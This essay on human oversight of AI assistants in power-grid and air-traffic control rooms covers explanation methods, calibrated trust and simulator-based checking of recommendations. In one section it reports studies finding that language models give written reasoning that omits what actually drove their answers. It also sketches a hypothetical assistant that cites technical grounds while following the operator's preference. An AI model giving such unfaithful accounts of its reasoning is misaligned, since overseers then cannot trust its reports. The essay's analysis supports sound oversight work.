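An operator who sees "+12" next to the outage will be tempted to subtract it from 104 and conclude that postponing the maintenance would bring the line down to 92%. Under the five rules the answer is 84%. On another grid, with exactly the same display, the line would still overload:

| Points of load | Grid A | Grid B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wind adds, without the outage | 10 | 28 |
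| Wind adds, with the outage | 26 | 8 |
| Shapley value of wind | 18 | 18 |
| Outage adds, without strong wind | 4 | 22 |
| Outage adds, with strong wind | 20 | 2 |
| Shapley value of the outage | 12 | 12 |
| Forecast with the outage postponed | 84% | 102% |

The five rules describe grid A. On grid B, most of the wind power reaches the threatened line through the line that is due for maintenance. Taking that line out of service pushes other power onto the threatened line but also keeps most of the wind power away from it, so postponing the work achieves almost nothing. Subtraction gives the right answer only if the effects of the wind and the outage add together and the comparison day had no outage.

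In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that this problem arises more generally. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a person who knows only the SHAP values cannot be sure of doing better than a random guess about what happens when an input changes. A positive value does not imply that raising the input raises the output, and a value of zero does not imply that the input has no effect. The proof concerns the worst case, but they also found failures on eight standard datasets. It covers continuous inputs, such as wind speed, and doesn't strictly apply to an outage that is either on or off, but the two grids show that the same mistake is possible there.

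Their remedy is for the operator or the software to delete the outage from the inputs and run the forecast again. That would return 84% on grid A and 102% on grid B. However, this result shows how the model behaves, which may differ from how the grid behaves. If the company has always scheduled maintenance in mild weeks, the network may have learned to associate outages with low demand, and deleting one would then change the forecast for the wrong reason. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions describe causes only under assumptions that people rarely state and that hold even more rarely. A simulator that calculates the flows with the neighbouring line back in service is a better guide, because it works from the physics.

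The attribution doesn't reveal a faulty sensor either. Suppose the wind sensor is stuck on a reading from this morning's gale and the evening is calm. The network forecasts 104% from the false reading, and SHAP attributes 18 points to wind. That explanation is faithful to the model, but the forecast is wrong. An operator who knows that the wind has dropped might notice the contradiction, but a reading that was only slightly too high would look normal. An interpretable model has the same weakness, since it would apply its rules to the same false number.

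Detecting the fault requires comparison with another source, such as the output of the wind farms or a second station. Some systems have a separate model that looks for such anomalies. According to *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026), an explanation of that model's alarm can show whether the anomaly comes from the computer network, the physical grid or an inconsistency between the two.

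### Counterfactuals, maps and uncertainty

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the output to change. The software takes the current inputs and an alternative result, such as a load below 100%, and searches for a small change to the inputs that would produce that result. The operator might read, "Without the maintenance outage, the forecast would be 84%." This is easier to act on than a bar chart, and it answers the question the operator was trying to answer by subtraction.

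But there are usually many such changes, and the software has to pick one. "If the wind farms reduced their output" is more useful than "if the wind were weaker" because it suggests a remedy. Miller also objects that when the software explains a recommendation, a counterfactual can tell the operator why the system didn't rate another option best, but gives no reasons why that option might be right.

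Maps of safe and unsafe options show the alternatives as well as the recommended one. Cartocci and colleagues tested one with expert and student air traffic controllers. An algorithm searches for ways to keep aircraft apart and scores each on how long any conflict lasts, how far the aircraft fly and how many changes of direction they need. The plain version of the display shows only the best solution, with the orders to give and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heatmap version adds the paths the algorithm explored, good and bad. In one example, a controller could see that an Air France flight could continue or, less efficiently, turn left, while a KLM flight and an easyJet flight both had to turn left.

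The controller doesn't need to know how the algorithm works to use this map. The map shows room for manoeuvre, which helps if a pilot refuses an order or the controller knows of a reason to avoid the first choice. But it covers only what the algorithm explored, so an empty area may be dangerous or just unexamined. Options for different aircraft may also depend on one another, so a left turn may be safe only if another aircraft also turns.

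Uncertainty estimates give the operator a range instead of a single number. Engineers can derive them from a model's past errors or from the spread of many runs with slightly different inputs. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five percentage points, a forecast load of 104% of a line's rating has a 90% interval from about 96% to 112%, and the load has about a 79% chance of exceeding the rating. The estimate does not explain why the load is high, so it belongs to transparency more than to explainability. It may still be more useful than a reason, because an operator would treat a 79% risk differently from a 51% risk.

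Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, uses uncertainty estimates when it decides how much reserve power to keep ready, according to the Smith Institute's *Trustworthy AI series, part two*. Its models show the uncertainty with each output, and operators can test how the result changes under different assumptions. The Smith Institute built these models, and its account includes no figures on whether the decisions improved.

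A range is reliable only if the assumptions behind it hold. If 90% intervals contain the true load only 70% of the time, they make the forecast look more certain than it is. The frozen wind sensor could also produce a narrow interval around the wrong forecast, because the model's past errors may not include any from a similar fault.

### What the automation is doing, why, and what comes next

SHAP, counterfactuals and maps each explain a particular output. Agent transparency is a principle for designing the whole display: the automation shows what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Van de Merwe and colleagues call this "seeing into" the automation. Many designers follow the SAT model, short for situation awareness-based agent transparency, which has three levels. For the substation assistant, they might look like this:

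- *Level 1, the current state and aim:* the line is at 86% and rising, the aim is to keep it below 100% at 17:00, and the proposed action is to split the substation.
- *Level 2, the reasoning:* wind and the outage are raising the load, and the assistant preferred this layout because the simplest alternative breaks the N−1 rule.
- *Level 3, the projection:* after the switching, the line should be at 88% at 17:00 and its neighbour at 93%, each within about eight points.

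The levels match perception, understanding and anticipation, the three parts of situation awareness. In an example from van de Merwe and colleagues, the display for an autonomous member of a military squad showed its current resources, its priorities as it followed the squad, and the consequences for its future resources, together with the uncertainty.

A Level 2 display that takes its reasons from SHAP also has SHAP's problems. Level 3 is easier to check, because the operator can run the proposed layout through the simulator and see whether the neighbouring line ends up near 93%. If the simulator shows 108%, the operator has found a fault without knowing how the assistant reasoned.

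Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on agent transparency, eight of which used the SAT model. They also cite an earlier review which found that studies interpreted the model's levels differently, so the same type of information could be assigned to different levels in different studies. A claim that "Level 2 transparency" improves performance therefore means little unless the reader knows what information was displayed.

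### Evidence for and against several options

Miller objects to the usual practice of having an AI recommend an action and then defend it. People tend to fixate on a single recommendation, and the explanation mostly gives reasons to accept it. Miller compares this to a friend, Bluster, who always tells you what to do and why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. In an informal poll during a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence.

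The poll shows which friend an audience likes, but not which one leads to better decisions. Miller's stronger argument comes from research on experts, who often form a quick idea and then test it. In a study of trainee anaesthetists that Miller cites, those who fixated on their first idea did badly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did not do much better. The best trainees jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Miller proposes "evaluative AI" to support this habit. The system may narrow down the options, but the person chooses which to examine, and the system supplies evidence for and against each. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) tested a version that improved people's decisions but made them slightly more likely to neglect sound advice.

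Evaluative AI demands more mental effort than a single recommendation, and Miller admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence as well. He intends the approach for infrequent decisions with serious consequences, where the person has time to explore. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) lists critical infrastructure among the fields that evaluative AI suits, but it suits only some control-room jobs. A grid operator planning tomorrow's switching may have an hour to explore, but a railway dispatcher who gets new recommendations every minute does not.

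GridOptions, the tool in use at the Dutch transmission operator TenneT, comes close to Miller's idea. Operators use it in the evening to plan for the next day, on a part of the 110-kilovolt grid with nine controllable substations. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe how it works:

1. The tool takes in TenneT's grid model and the forecasts of generation and demand for each hour of the next day.
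2. It calculates the load on each line for every permitted combination of substation layouts, both with everything in service and after each single failure. A fast approximation makes this possible.
3. It searches for plans for the whole day, many times over, with different weights on low line loads, few switching times and simple layouts.
4. It groups similar plans and keeps 20 to 30 that differ from one another.
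5. TenneT's regular simulator recalculates the loads for these plans more exactly.

The operator sees a table of plans. For each hour, it gives the highest line load with everything in service, the highest load after a single failure, and the number of substations where switching is needed. Yellow and red mark the hours when a load passes a warning threshold. One plan might remove every overload but require switching at three substations, while another might need only one change but leave one hour marked red. The operator can open the detailed loads for any hour and a drawing of the switches. Viebahn and colleagues report that fairly simple plans often cut the load on congested lines by 10 to 20%.

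The table shows the consequences of each plan, calculated with the simulator that operators already use, but it does not explain how the search found the plan. The first version of the tool has no learned model at its core, and its makers mention machine learning only as a way to speed it up later. Its success therefore does not prove that operators would cope equally well with a black box, though the same table could display plans from a neural network unchanged.

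However, a new set of plans each evening risked overloading the operators, who must understand a plan thoroughly before they can use it. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist, which it updates perhaps once a month after going through the new plans with the operators. It gave up some of the tool's ability to find the best plan for each day so that the operators could judge the plans they were offered.

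GridOptions also falls short of Miller's proposal because operators can compare the tool's plans but cannot enter their own and get the evidence for and against them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues recommend adding this feature, along with estimates of uncertainty, which the tool also lacks. Without them, a plan that keeps a line at 98% looks safe even if the forecast is often wrong by five percentage points.

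*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with all eight senior operators who use the tool. Everyone completed the eleven tasks, four of them without help or questions. Recordings of three operators show that they first looked at the default plan, found the overloaded hours and lines, and only then turned to the alternatives. They had formed their own view of the problem before they saw any solutions, which is what Miller hoped for. The operators' average trust score was a moderate 69 out of 100. But the trial included no poor plans, so it cannot show whether the table helps anyone reject one.

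### Reasons written by a language model

Some newer assistants give written explanations. Eurelectric's *Enline* (2026) describes an AI agent that runs a control room's analysis tools and briefs the operators. Written explanations are easier to read than a bar chart, and an operator can ask follow-up questions, but the value of the explanations depends on their source.

A language model can put another method's results into words. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026) combines a neural network that detects electrical faults, SHAP values for its outputs, and explanations written by a language model. The language model may summarise the SHAP values badly, and SHAP may mislead in the ways described above, but an engineer can at least check the text against the values, for example when it gives voltage as the main reason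 for an output.

The case is different if the language model itself chooses the remedy and then gives its reasons. It generates the reasons as it generates any other text, and nothing guarantees that they describe the computation behind the choice. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Anthropic, traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. One path in the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. That method is a valid way to add, but the network had not used it.

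Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but that reasoning can leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In the remaining cases, the reasoning gave other grounds for the answer.

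Newer models have replaced both, and these rates may not hold for them or for work in a control room. A similar failure could still occur there. For example, an operator might type, "I'd rather not postpone the maintenance, what should we do?" The assistant recommends splitting the substation and cites line loads and the N−1 rule, but the operator's stated preference decided the choice. The operator would take the recommendation as independent support for a view that the assistant had picked up from the question.

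A written reason can still be useful when it contains claims that can be checked without knowing how the model works. For example, a simulator can check in time whether "This layout keeps every line below 95% after any single failure" is true. The operator can't check "I chose this layout because it is the most robust" before 16:50, because that is a claim about the model's own workings.

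## Must people trust an AI system in order to oversee it?

An operator working to a deadline cannot check every claim an AI assistant makes and must take some on trust. Many people in the infrastructure industry treat trust as a condition for using AI at all. But automation researchers have long worried that people who trust a system stop checking it.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people work with machines, defines trust as the attitude that a machine or another person will help when the outcome is uncertain and the person who trusts is vulnerable. Someone who loses nothing if a system fails therefore has no need to trust it.

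Lee and See treat trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a system, such as that it was right all winter. Trust shapes the intention to use the system, and that intention leads to reliance, the act of using it, if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an assistant but work by hand because setting it up would take too long, or distrust it but follow it because company procedure requires this. *On the Establishment of Trust* (Lipps and Sinthungu, 2026) reports that in many cases people rely on AI to comply with their organisation rather than because they believe in the system. We therefore can't tell how much operators trusted an assistant from a log in which they accepted 95% of its recommendations.

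Trustworthiness is a property of the system. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines it relative to a "contract", a stated or implied commitment about what the system will do. A system is trustworthy for a contract if it can keep that commitment. A person trusts the system for that contract if they perceive it as trustworthy and accept being vulnerable to its actions. Trustworthiness can therefore be judged only for a particular contract, not in general. The substation assistant, for example, might be trustworthy for the contract "no line will exceed its rating after this switching" but not for "no crew is at work where the switching happens".

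People can trust an automated system more or less than they should. When a navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See give both cases as examples of inappropriate reliance.

People's trust in a system can match its trustworthiness without being caused by it. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and they propose testing this by measuring people's trust, changing how good the system is, and measuring trust again. A grid company could do this in a simulator by replacing the assistant's model with a worse one without changing the screen. If the operators' trust never fell, it must have come from something else, perhaps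 the look of the screen. Lee and See cite a study in which pilots were more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it included detailed pictures.

Unwarranted trust does no harm while the system works well, but it becomes harmful when the system deteriorates, because the operator will go on trusting it as much as before.

Jacovi and colleagues also distinguish distrust from the absence of trust. An operator on the first day with a new assistant may have no view of it, whereas one who distrusts it expects it to fail. If a system can't keep a contract, Jacovi and colleagues want its users to distrust it for that contract. *Healthy distrust in AI systems* (2025) goes further and treats some distrust as a crucial part of any use of AI that respects human autonomy.

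### Whose trust, and in what

Leyli-abadi and colleagues call trust a cornerstone of decision-making frameworks for critical infrastructure. They list operators, supervisors and regulators among the people who deal with such a system, and one could add unions and the public. These people would be trusting different things, and would do different things as a result:

| Who | What they might trust | What they decide |
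|---|---|---|
| Operator | This recommendation is sound | Whether to accept it or check it |
| Manager | The assistant is worth its cost and risk | Whether to buy it and how many staff to keep |
| Regulator | The company has the assistant under control | Whether to allow it |
| Union | The company won't use it to cut jobs or blame staff | Whether to cooperate |
| Public | The lights will stay on | Whether to tolerate it |

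These kinds of trust need not rise and fall together. A regulator may trust a company because its operators are suspicious of the assistant and check all its advice. A manager may trust the assistant so much that the company removes the second operator from the night shift, leaving the remaining one without time to check. A union may think the assistant's forecasts are excellent and still expect the company to use records of rejected advice against union members.

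Only the operator's trust directly affects whether a bad layout gets through at 16:50. The other kinds of trust determine whether the assistant is used at all and how many people watch it.

### Trust as a condition of adoption

Much of the industry's writing on trust is about getting AI into use. One example comes from DNV (2026), which describes itself as an assurance and risk management company. Its *Managing AI system risk within energy networks through digital trust* defines digital trust as justified confidence, of a kind relevant to regulators, that AI-enabled systems will behave predictably, "remain under control" and serve the public interest. World Oil's *DNV warns AI scaling in energy networks requires digital trust* (2026) quotes a DNV executive as saying that digital trust "is what allows operators to deploy AI with confidence", where "operators" means the companies that run the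 networks. His colleague Graham Faiz said in OGN's *Digital trust will ‘unlock’ millions in stranded energy innovation capital* that hundreds of millions of pounds sit in AI pilots that work technically but lack the trust needed for full deployment.

This may well be true, but it is a claim about adoption. A company that never deploys an assistant isn't overseeing it badly, because it has nothing to oversee. DNV's own definition puts oversight before trust. If digital trust includes justified confidence that a system will remain under control, a company first needs some working means of control.

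DNV's *Optimizing Human-AI Collaboration for Trustworthy and Responsible Industrial AI* comes closer to a claim about oversight. It argues that an AI system can realise its potential only if people are "able and willing to collaborate with it as intended", and calls user trust especially critical. In its opening story, an invented grid operator called Anna receives a recommendation during a snowstorm to shift load onto neighbouring lines. She draws on years of experience and authorises it in seconds, and the grid stays stable because the recommendation is sound. If it had broken the N−1 rule on one of those lines, an operator who approved it in seconds might have missed the violation too. The article does warn against over-reliance, and says it is risky to make people the last line of defence against AI failures.

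Suppliers make a similar argument. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026) presents the view of Mark Robens of Siemens Energy that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected operational data. Siemens Energy sells control systems for power plants, and DNV's article ends by pointing readers to the company's advice on building trust. These interests don't make the claims false, but both companies gain when customers use more AI, while good oversight sometimes means refusing to use it.

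### Why an overseer might need trust

The argument that oversight requires trust is that people ignore or switch off machines they distrust. An AI system that is switched off produces nothing to oversee, and if it stays on but everyone ignores it, its warnings don't protect anyone.

Lee and See describe how low trust can persist when it leads operators to avoid a system. Operators who don't use the system have little chance to see it work, so their trust is unlikely to grow. In studies they review, people who had first met an unreliable system also continued to trust it less after it improved, and people who had expected perfection sometimes gave up on automation that was good but imperfect.

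However, people can sometimes learn about a system they distrust. Lee and See point out that operators can observe some automation without relying on it. An operator who ignores a forecast at 16:00 can still see at 17:00 whether the line overloaded, if nobody has acted in the meantime. With automation that acts by itself, such as a pump controller, operators see how it performs only when they hand over control. Distrust is therefore a bigger obstacle to overseeing AI that acts than to overseeing AI that forecasts or recommends. Most of the AI in today's control rooms does not act. Where it does, a company can let operators watch it in a simulator before they hand over control.

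Heeding a warning also takes much less than trust. Suppose only one in ten of an assistant's overload warnings is right. The next one is probably wrong, but an operator should still check it if that takes two minutes and a missed overload could black out a region. The operator only needs to believe that the warnings carry some information.

An operator who thinks the assistant's recommendations have no value will ignore them, so the argument that oversight requires trust has some force in that case. Even then, the company can require operators to run every recommendation through the simulator.

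Finally, rejecting a system can be good oversight. An operator who stops using the assistant because it gives bad advice, and reports why, has done their job. The argument shows that people need some confidence in a system to keep using it by choice, but not that they must expect it to be right in order to catch its errors.

### Why trust can weaken checking

Lee and See report that people monitor automation less often when they trust it highly, so their trust may keep growing even though faults occasionally occur. In experiments they review, people detected almost all of the automation's failures when monitoring was their only task, but far fewer when they also had other tasks and the automation was highly reliable. The result was the same with experienced pilots and with infrequent faults. Control-room operators nearly always have other tasks. *Automation bias in the AI Act* explains that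 the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make overseers aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI.

Mica Endsley, a leading researcher on situation awareness, calls the general problem the automation conundrum. Endsley (2018) writes in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* that overseers tend to miss critical information and struggle to take over when engineers automate more of a system or make its automation more dependable. This is partly because they turn their attention to other things, and partly because people understand a situation less well when they watch passively than when they do the work. Endsley had already set out the idea in *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of several decades of research.

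Endsley's figures for self-driving cars show how quickly chances to practise taking over can become rare. Google's test cars drove an average of 1,244 miles between disengagements of the automation in 2015, and 5,596 miles by 2017. A safety driver who last had to take over thousands of miles ago is out of practice and has little reason to expect to be needed at any given moment.

Despite the conundrum, more reliable automation can make a grid safer. Suppose that 50 of an assistant's 1,000 recommendations are faulty and the operator stops 60% of them, so 20 get through. An improved version makes only 10 faulty recommendations, but the operator now pays less attention and stops just 20% of them, so 8 get through. The grid is safer even though oversight has become much worse. The danger is that the company assumes its operator still stops 60% of faults. It would then expect only 4 to get through,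 and might give the assistant more freedom based on that figure.

Recruiting suspicious operators might not improve oversight, because it is not clear that trusting people are worse at the job. Lee and See cite an experiment in which, under one condition, the reliability of the automation stayed constant. In that condition, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53% of its failures, while people who scored low detected 19%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, though they say the idea needs more research. Checking a very reliable system less often can also be a sensible use of limited attention.

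### Institutions that distrust the overseer

In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) argues that institutions should distrust the people who oversee AI and plan for their failure, because overseers may lack competence or their employer may give them the wrong incentives. The idea comes from democratic theory, in which courts, elections and the separation of powers guard against officials who may abuse their position. Citizens can trust a government more because of these checks.

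Laux derives six principles from this tradition, mainly for public bodies but with possible uses in the private sector. A grid company might apply them like this:

- *Justification*: it tests whether its operators catch faulty recommendations before it claims that they provide oversight.
- *Periodical mandates*: it changes its outside auditors from time to time, so that they don't come to depend on the AI's developer for work.
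- *Collective decisions*: it requires more than one person to approve the riskiest switching.
- *Limited competence of institutions*: it gives no single body the power both to run the oversight and to judge it.
- *Justiciability and accountability*: it lets people whom a bad decision has harmed challenge it and seek redress.
- *Transparency*: it publishes how the oversight works and how well operators did in the tests.

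The principles can conflict. New auditors know less about the system than the ones they replace, and Laux notes that groups can amplify their members' errors as well as correct them. But most of these measures would protect the grid whether the operator on duty trusted the assistant too much or too little.

For the public, oversight may need to come before trust, which reverses the usual order. Laux cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop. If that human is ineffective, people's trust is misplaced and may harm them. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* also asks in its subtitle whether oversight could be "a way to induce unwarranted trust in AI". On this view, good oversight gives people a reason to trust, so a company is wrong to ask for trust first.

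### Trust that follows reliability

The usual reply to both arguments is that an overseer's trust should match what the system can do. This is called calibrated trust. Lee and See advise designers to aim for "appropriate trust not greater trust".

A graph can compare the operator's trust with the assistant's reliability. The horizontal axis shows reliability, from 0 to 100%, and the vertical axis shows trust, measured as how likely the operator thinks a recommendation is to be sound. On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, trust equals reliability. Points above the diagonal mean too much trust, and points below it mean too little. Each situation has its own point because an assistant may be excellent on a calm day but poor in a storm.

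Take an invented assistant that makes 100 recommendations:

| | Ordinary weather | Storms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Recommendations | 80 | 20 |
| Sound | 76 | 14 |
| Faulty | 4 | 6 |
| Reliability | 95% | 70% |
| Operator's trust | 90% | 90% |

Overall, 90 of the 100 recommendations are sound, so an operator who always expects 90% is right on average. On the graph, however, the point for ordinary weather lies slightly below the diagonal and the point for storms lies far above it. In Lee and See's terms, this operator's trust has poor *resolution*, because a large change in reliability produces no change in trust. They use *specificity* for how closely trust follows a particular function of the system or a particular moment.

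Suppose the operator has time to check only 20 of the 100 recommendations thoroughly, and that a thorough check always exposes a fault. Checking 20 at random will find two of the ten faults on average, while checking the 20 made during storms will find six. Knowing where the assistant is weak therefore lets the operator find three times as many faults, with no extra work and no change in average trust.

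Jacovi and colleagues similarly argue that even if a model is right only half the time, a user can still trust it when it is likely to be right, provided its errors follow a pattern the user can recognise. As an extreme example, an assistant that was always right in calm weather and always wrong in storms would be easy to oversee, and easier than one that made random errors one time in fifty.

Calibrated trust is therefore a better target than high trust, but it doesn't catch every fault. An operator who correctly expects the assistant to be right 95% of the time can't tell which 5% of its recommendations are wrong, so four faulty ones still get through in ordinary weather. Calibration also doesn't settle how much to check, because that depends on how much harm a missed fault could do as well as how likely it is.

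Operators also have to find out how reliable the assistant is. Lee and See describe people as basing their trust on three kinds of information: the system's performance, the process by which it works, and its designers' purpose in building it. A record of performance is the most direct, but it builds up slowly when faults are rare. After 300 storm recommendations without a fault, an operator can say with 95% confidence only that the fault rate is below about 1%.

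A system's good record may not apply to current conditions. Endsley argues that informed trust requires situation awareness, and lists questions an overseer should be able to answer: whether the system is working, whether it is getting good data, whether conditions are within the range it was programmed for, and whether its actions will serve the overseer's goals. If a wind sensor froze, the answer to the second question would be "no", however well the assistant had performed all year. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) discuss definitions of trust in which the first stage is an accurate mental model that lets the operator understand and predict the system.

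### How UK air traffic controllers learn what to trust

In *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) examine how people acquire this knowledge on the job. Their ethnographic study, which is still under way, is part of Project Bluebird, in which the air traffic company NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute are developing AI agents to manage aircraft. The researchers observed controllers at work in two UK operations rooms and trainees in simulators. They also held discussions, averaging about an hour, with 12 controllers and with instructors at a training college, then transcribed the recordings and analysed them for themes.

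Air traffic controllers work in "watches", groups that follow the same shift pattern. Before an aircraft crosses from one sector to another, the two controllers agree on its heading and altitude. If one then hands it over differently, colleagues consider that bad work. Controllers in a watch thus get to know each other's skills, and one controller said that trust in colleagues improves the whole system. Watch members also swap tips about their tools, and different watches use the same equipment in different ways.

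One of those tools warns of aircraft that may come too close to each other. A controller recalled that at least half of the potential conflicts it flagged "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another said that 90% of what a tool did was "spot on" but that some situations called for caution: "I've been caught out here before." The two controllers may have meant different tools or kinds of traffic, so their figures don't necessarily contradict each other.

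Procter and Rouncefield call this knowledge "trust contours", like lines on a map that separate areas of higher and lower trust. Controllers learn these contours from experience and colleagues, and they learn workarounds for the areas where a tool is weak. Procter and Rouncefield conclude that AI tools can be useful in air traffic control without being perfectly dependable, as long as controllers can recognise these boundaries and know how to react.

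These controllers work every day with warnings that they often disbelieve, which is good evidence that overseers do not need a high level of trust. It is weaker evidence that the controllers disbelieve the right warnings, because the study did not measure how often they dismissed a real conflict. UK air traffic control is safe, as Procter and Rouncefield say, but procedures, pilots and onboard collision-avoidance equipment also contribute to that safety. The errors that the controllers describe are mostly false warnings, which are frequent and soon recognised as false. Conflicts that the tool fails to detect are much rarer, and controllers learn less about them from experience.

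Procter and Rouncefield ask for training that covers the weaknesses of AI agents as well as their strengths, and for agents whose behaviour is transparent enough that controllers can connect it with the circumstances in which it occurs. They expect explanation techniques to be critically important for this. They consider the informal exchange of tips as important as formal training, but a company could easily damage that exchange by accident, for instance by spreading a watch across several sites.

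Lipps and Sinthungu point out that people must recalibrate their trust in a system when developers update or retrain it. A controller who has spent two years learning that an agent handles climbing aircraft badly may find after an update that it handles them well but has become worse at something else. Some of the watch's tips would be out of date, and nobody would know which ones. Controllers would need to hear what had changed and practise with the new version before using it on live traffic.

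### A grid agent that warns when it is unsure

Operators would not have to find every weakness for themselves if the system could signal when it was likely to fail. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, made this the subject of a competition for AI agents that run a simulated grid, which attracted 100 participants. They took their account of trust from Charles Green's Trust Equation, which has three ingredients:

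- *credibility*, which grows when an agent is transparent and explains what it proposes;
- *reliability*, which requires consistent actions and some estimate of the agent's own limits;
- *intimacy*, which develops over a working relationship and suffers when an agent wastes the operator's attention or fails without warning.

They turned this into a contest by letting each agent raise an alarm when it had low confidence in its actions and name the part of the grid at risk. Each alarm used one unit of an "attention budget", which held at most three units and refilled at 1.5 a day. An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before a failure, and scored best at 35 minutes. A later alarm would leave an operator no time to study the problem, and an earlier one would be too vague to be useful. The budget stood in for the operator and no real person took part, so the contest tested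 how well agents could warn but not whether anyone would trust them.

The two best agents each kept the grid running in 16 of 24 week-long scenarios. The winner gave a valid alarm before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Someone who relied on the winner's alarms would have had no useful warning of the other three blackouts. Marot and colleagues concluded that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

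They then tested a simple rule that raised an alarm whenever one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid alarm in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when paired with an agent that never acted, but in only 10 when paired with an agent that searched for remedies. A better rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these figures to 21 and 13. The more capable agent had already dealt with the simple overloads, and the remaining failures were harder to foresee.

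## Must an AI system be explainable in order to be overseen?

An overseer who can't count on an AI system to warn of its own failures has to spot bad advice some other way, and a common proposal is to look at the reasons behind it. Gaube and colleagues write that transparency, explainability and information about uncertainty "may be prerequisites for effective oversight". For explainability, the argument needs roughly four premises:

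1. Overseers must tell faulty outputs from sound ones in time.
2. To do so, they must know the system's reasons.
3. If the model is opaque, they can learn its reasons only through explanations.
4. Overseers who get explanations will use them to tell faulty outputs from sound ones.

If the first three premises are true, nobody can oversee an opaque model without explanations. But these premises do not show that explanations help, since an operator might ignore or misread them. A company that hopes to improve oversight by adding explanations therefore also needs the fourth premise to be true.

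### Must someone recognise faulty outputs?

Good safeguards can sometimes spare people from having to tell faulty outputs from sound ones. For example, railway signalling keeps trains apart whatever the rescheduling software produces. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe a highly automated way of working in which the AI supplies simple, self-contained functions that the operator combines to complete a task. These functions remain black boxes, and ideally the operator never has to intervene in them.

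But the same framework requires the system to fall back to less automation when a fault occurs, so that a person can step in. A person or another system must first notice the fault. Safeguards also stop only the faults their designers foresaw. Overseers may therefore not need to judge every output, but they need a way to recognise when outputs have gone wrong. For the substation assistant, which needs approval for each recommendation, the premise holds as it stands.

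### Checking the layout instead of the reasons

The claim that overseers must know the system's reasons is much weaker, and the ordinary work of grid operators counts against it. Suppose the assistant recommends at 16:00 that the operator split the substation. The operator loads the forecast for 17:00 into a power-flow simulator and applies the proposed switching. The simulator then calculates from the laws of physics how much power each line will carry. If every line stays within its limit, the simulator repeats the calculation with each element removed in turn.

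The layout passes the N−1 check if no line exceeds its limit in any of these runs. A single overload, such as a neighbouring line at 112% of its limit after the loss of a transformer, is enough to reject it. The operator can apply this check without knowing why the AI chose the layout.

In a hypothetical grid with 200 elements, where each calculation takes half a second, testing the loss of each element takes 100 seconds. Testing the loss of every pair requires 19,900 calculations and takes almost three hours. An operator who considers only the 30 elements nearest the substation has 435 pairs to test, which takes less than four minutes.

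Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, propose a similar shortcut for TenneT, after two think-aloud sessions with operators in its control room. When an element fails unexpectedly, the operator would restrict the calculation to one region and to less than five minutes, and the AI would look for a plan that could withstand two losses. They have yet to test this design in operation.

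In grid assistants built on language models, the model often interprets the request and selects actions, while established engineering tools calculate the power flows, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026). One system, Grid-Agent, tests a remedy in isolation and can undo it before accepting it. The review adds that operators need to understand the assumptions and calculations behind a recommendation. However, an operator can know which forecast and line limits went into a calculation without knowing why the model proposed the action.

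TenneT's operators also judge plans by their effects. Viebahn and colleagues broke down the operators' use of GridOptions into 20 steps, from choosing the data to viewing the exact switching actions. In between, the operators compared the loads on particular lines with and without each plan. No step involved finding out how the search had arrived at a plan. The tool doesn't offer that information, so the recordings can't show whether operators would want it. The eight operators differed in how much transparency they said they needed.

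People can also have reasons for a switching action and still be wrong. On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid company E.ON Netz switched off a major double line after concluding from experience, without an N−1 calculation, that this was safe. Half an hour later another line was close to its limit. The dispatchers, again without a simulation, connected two busbars, the conductors that join lines in a substation. They expected the current on the line to fall by 80 amperes, but it rose. The line disconnected, others followed, and more than 15 million households lost power.

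UCTE's *System Disturbance on 4 November 2006*, the official investigation by Europe's association of grid operators, names the breach of the N−1 rule as one of two main causes. It recommends that operators regularly use numerical simulation to check their remedies. No AI took part in these decisions, and the dispatchers could presumably have explained their thinking, but a simulation would have been more useful.

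### Answers that are easier to check than to find

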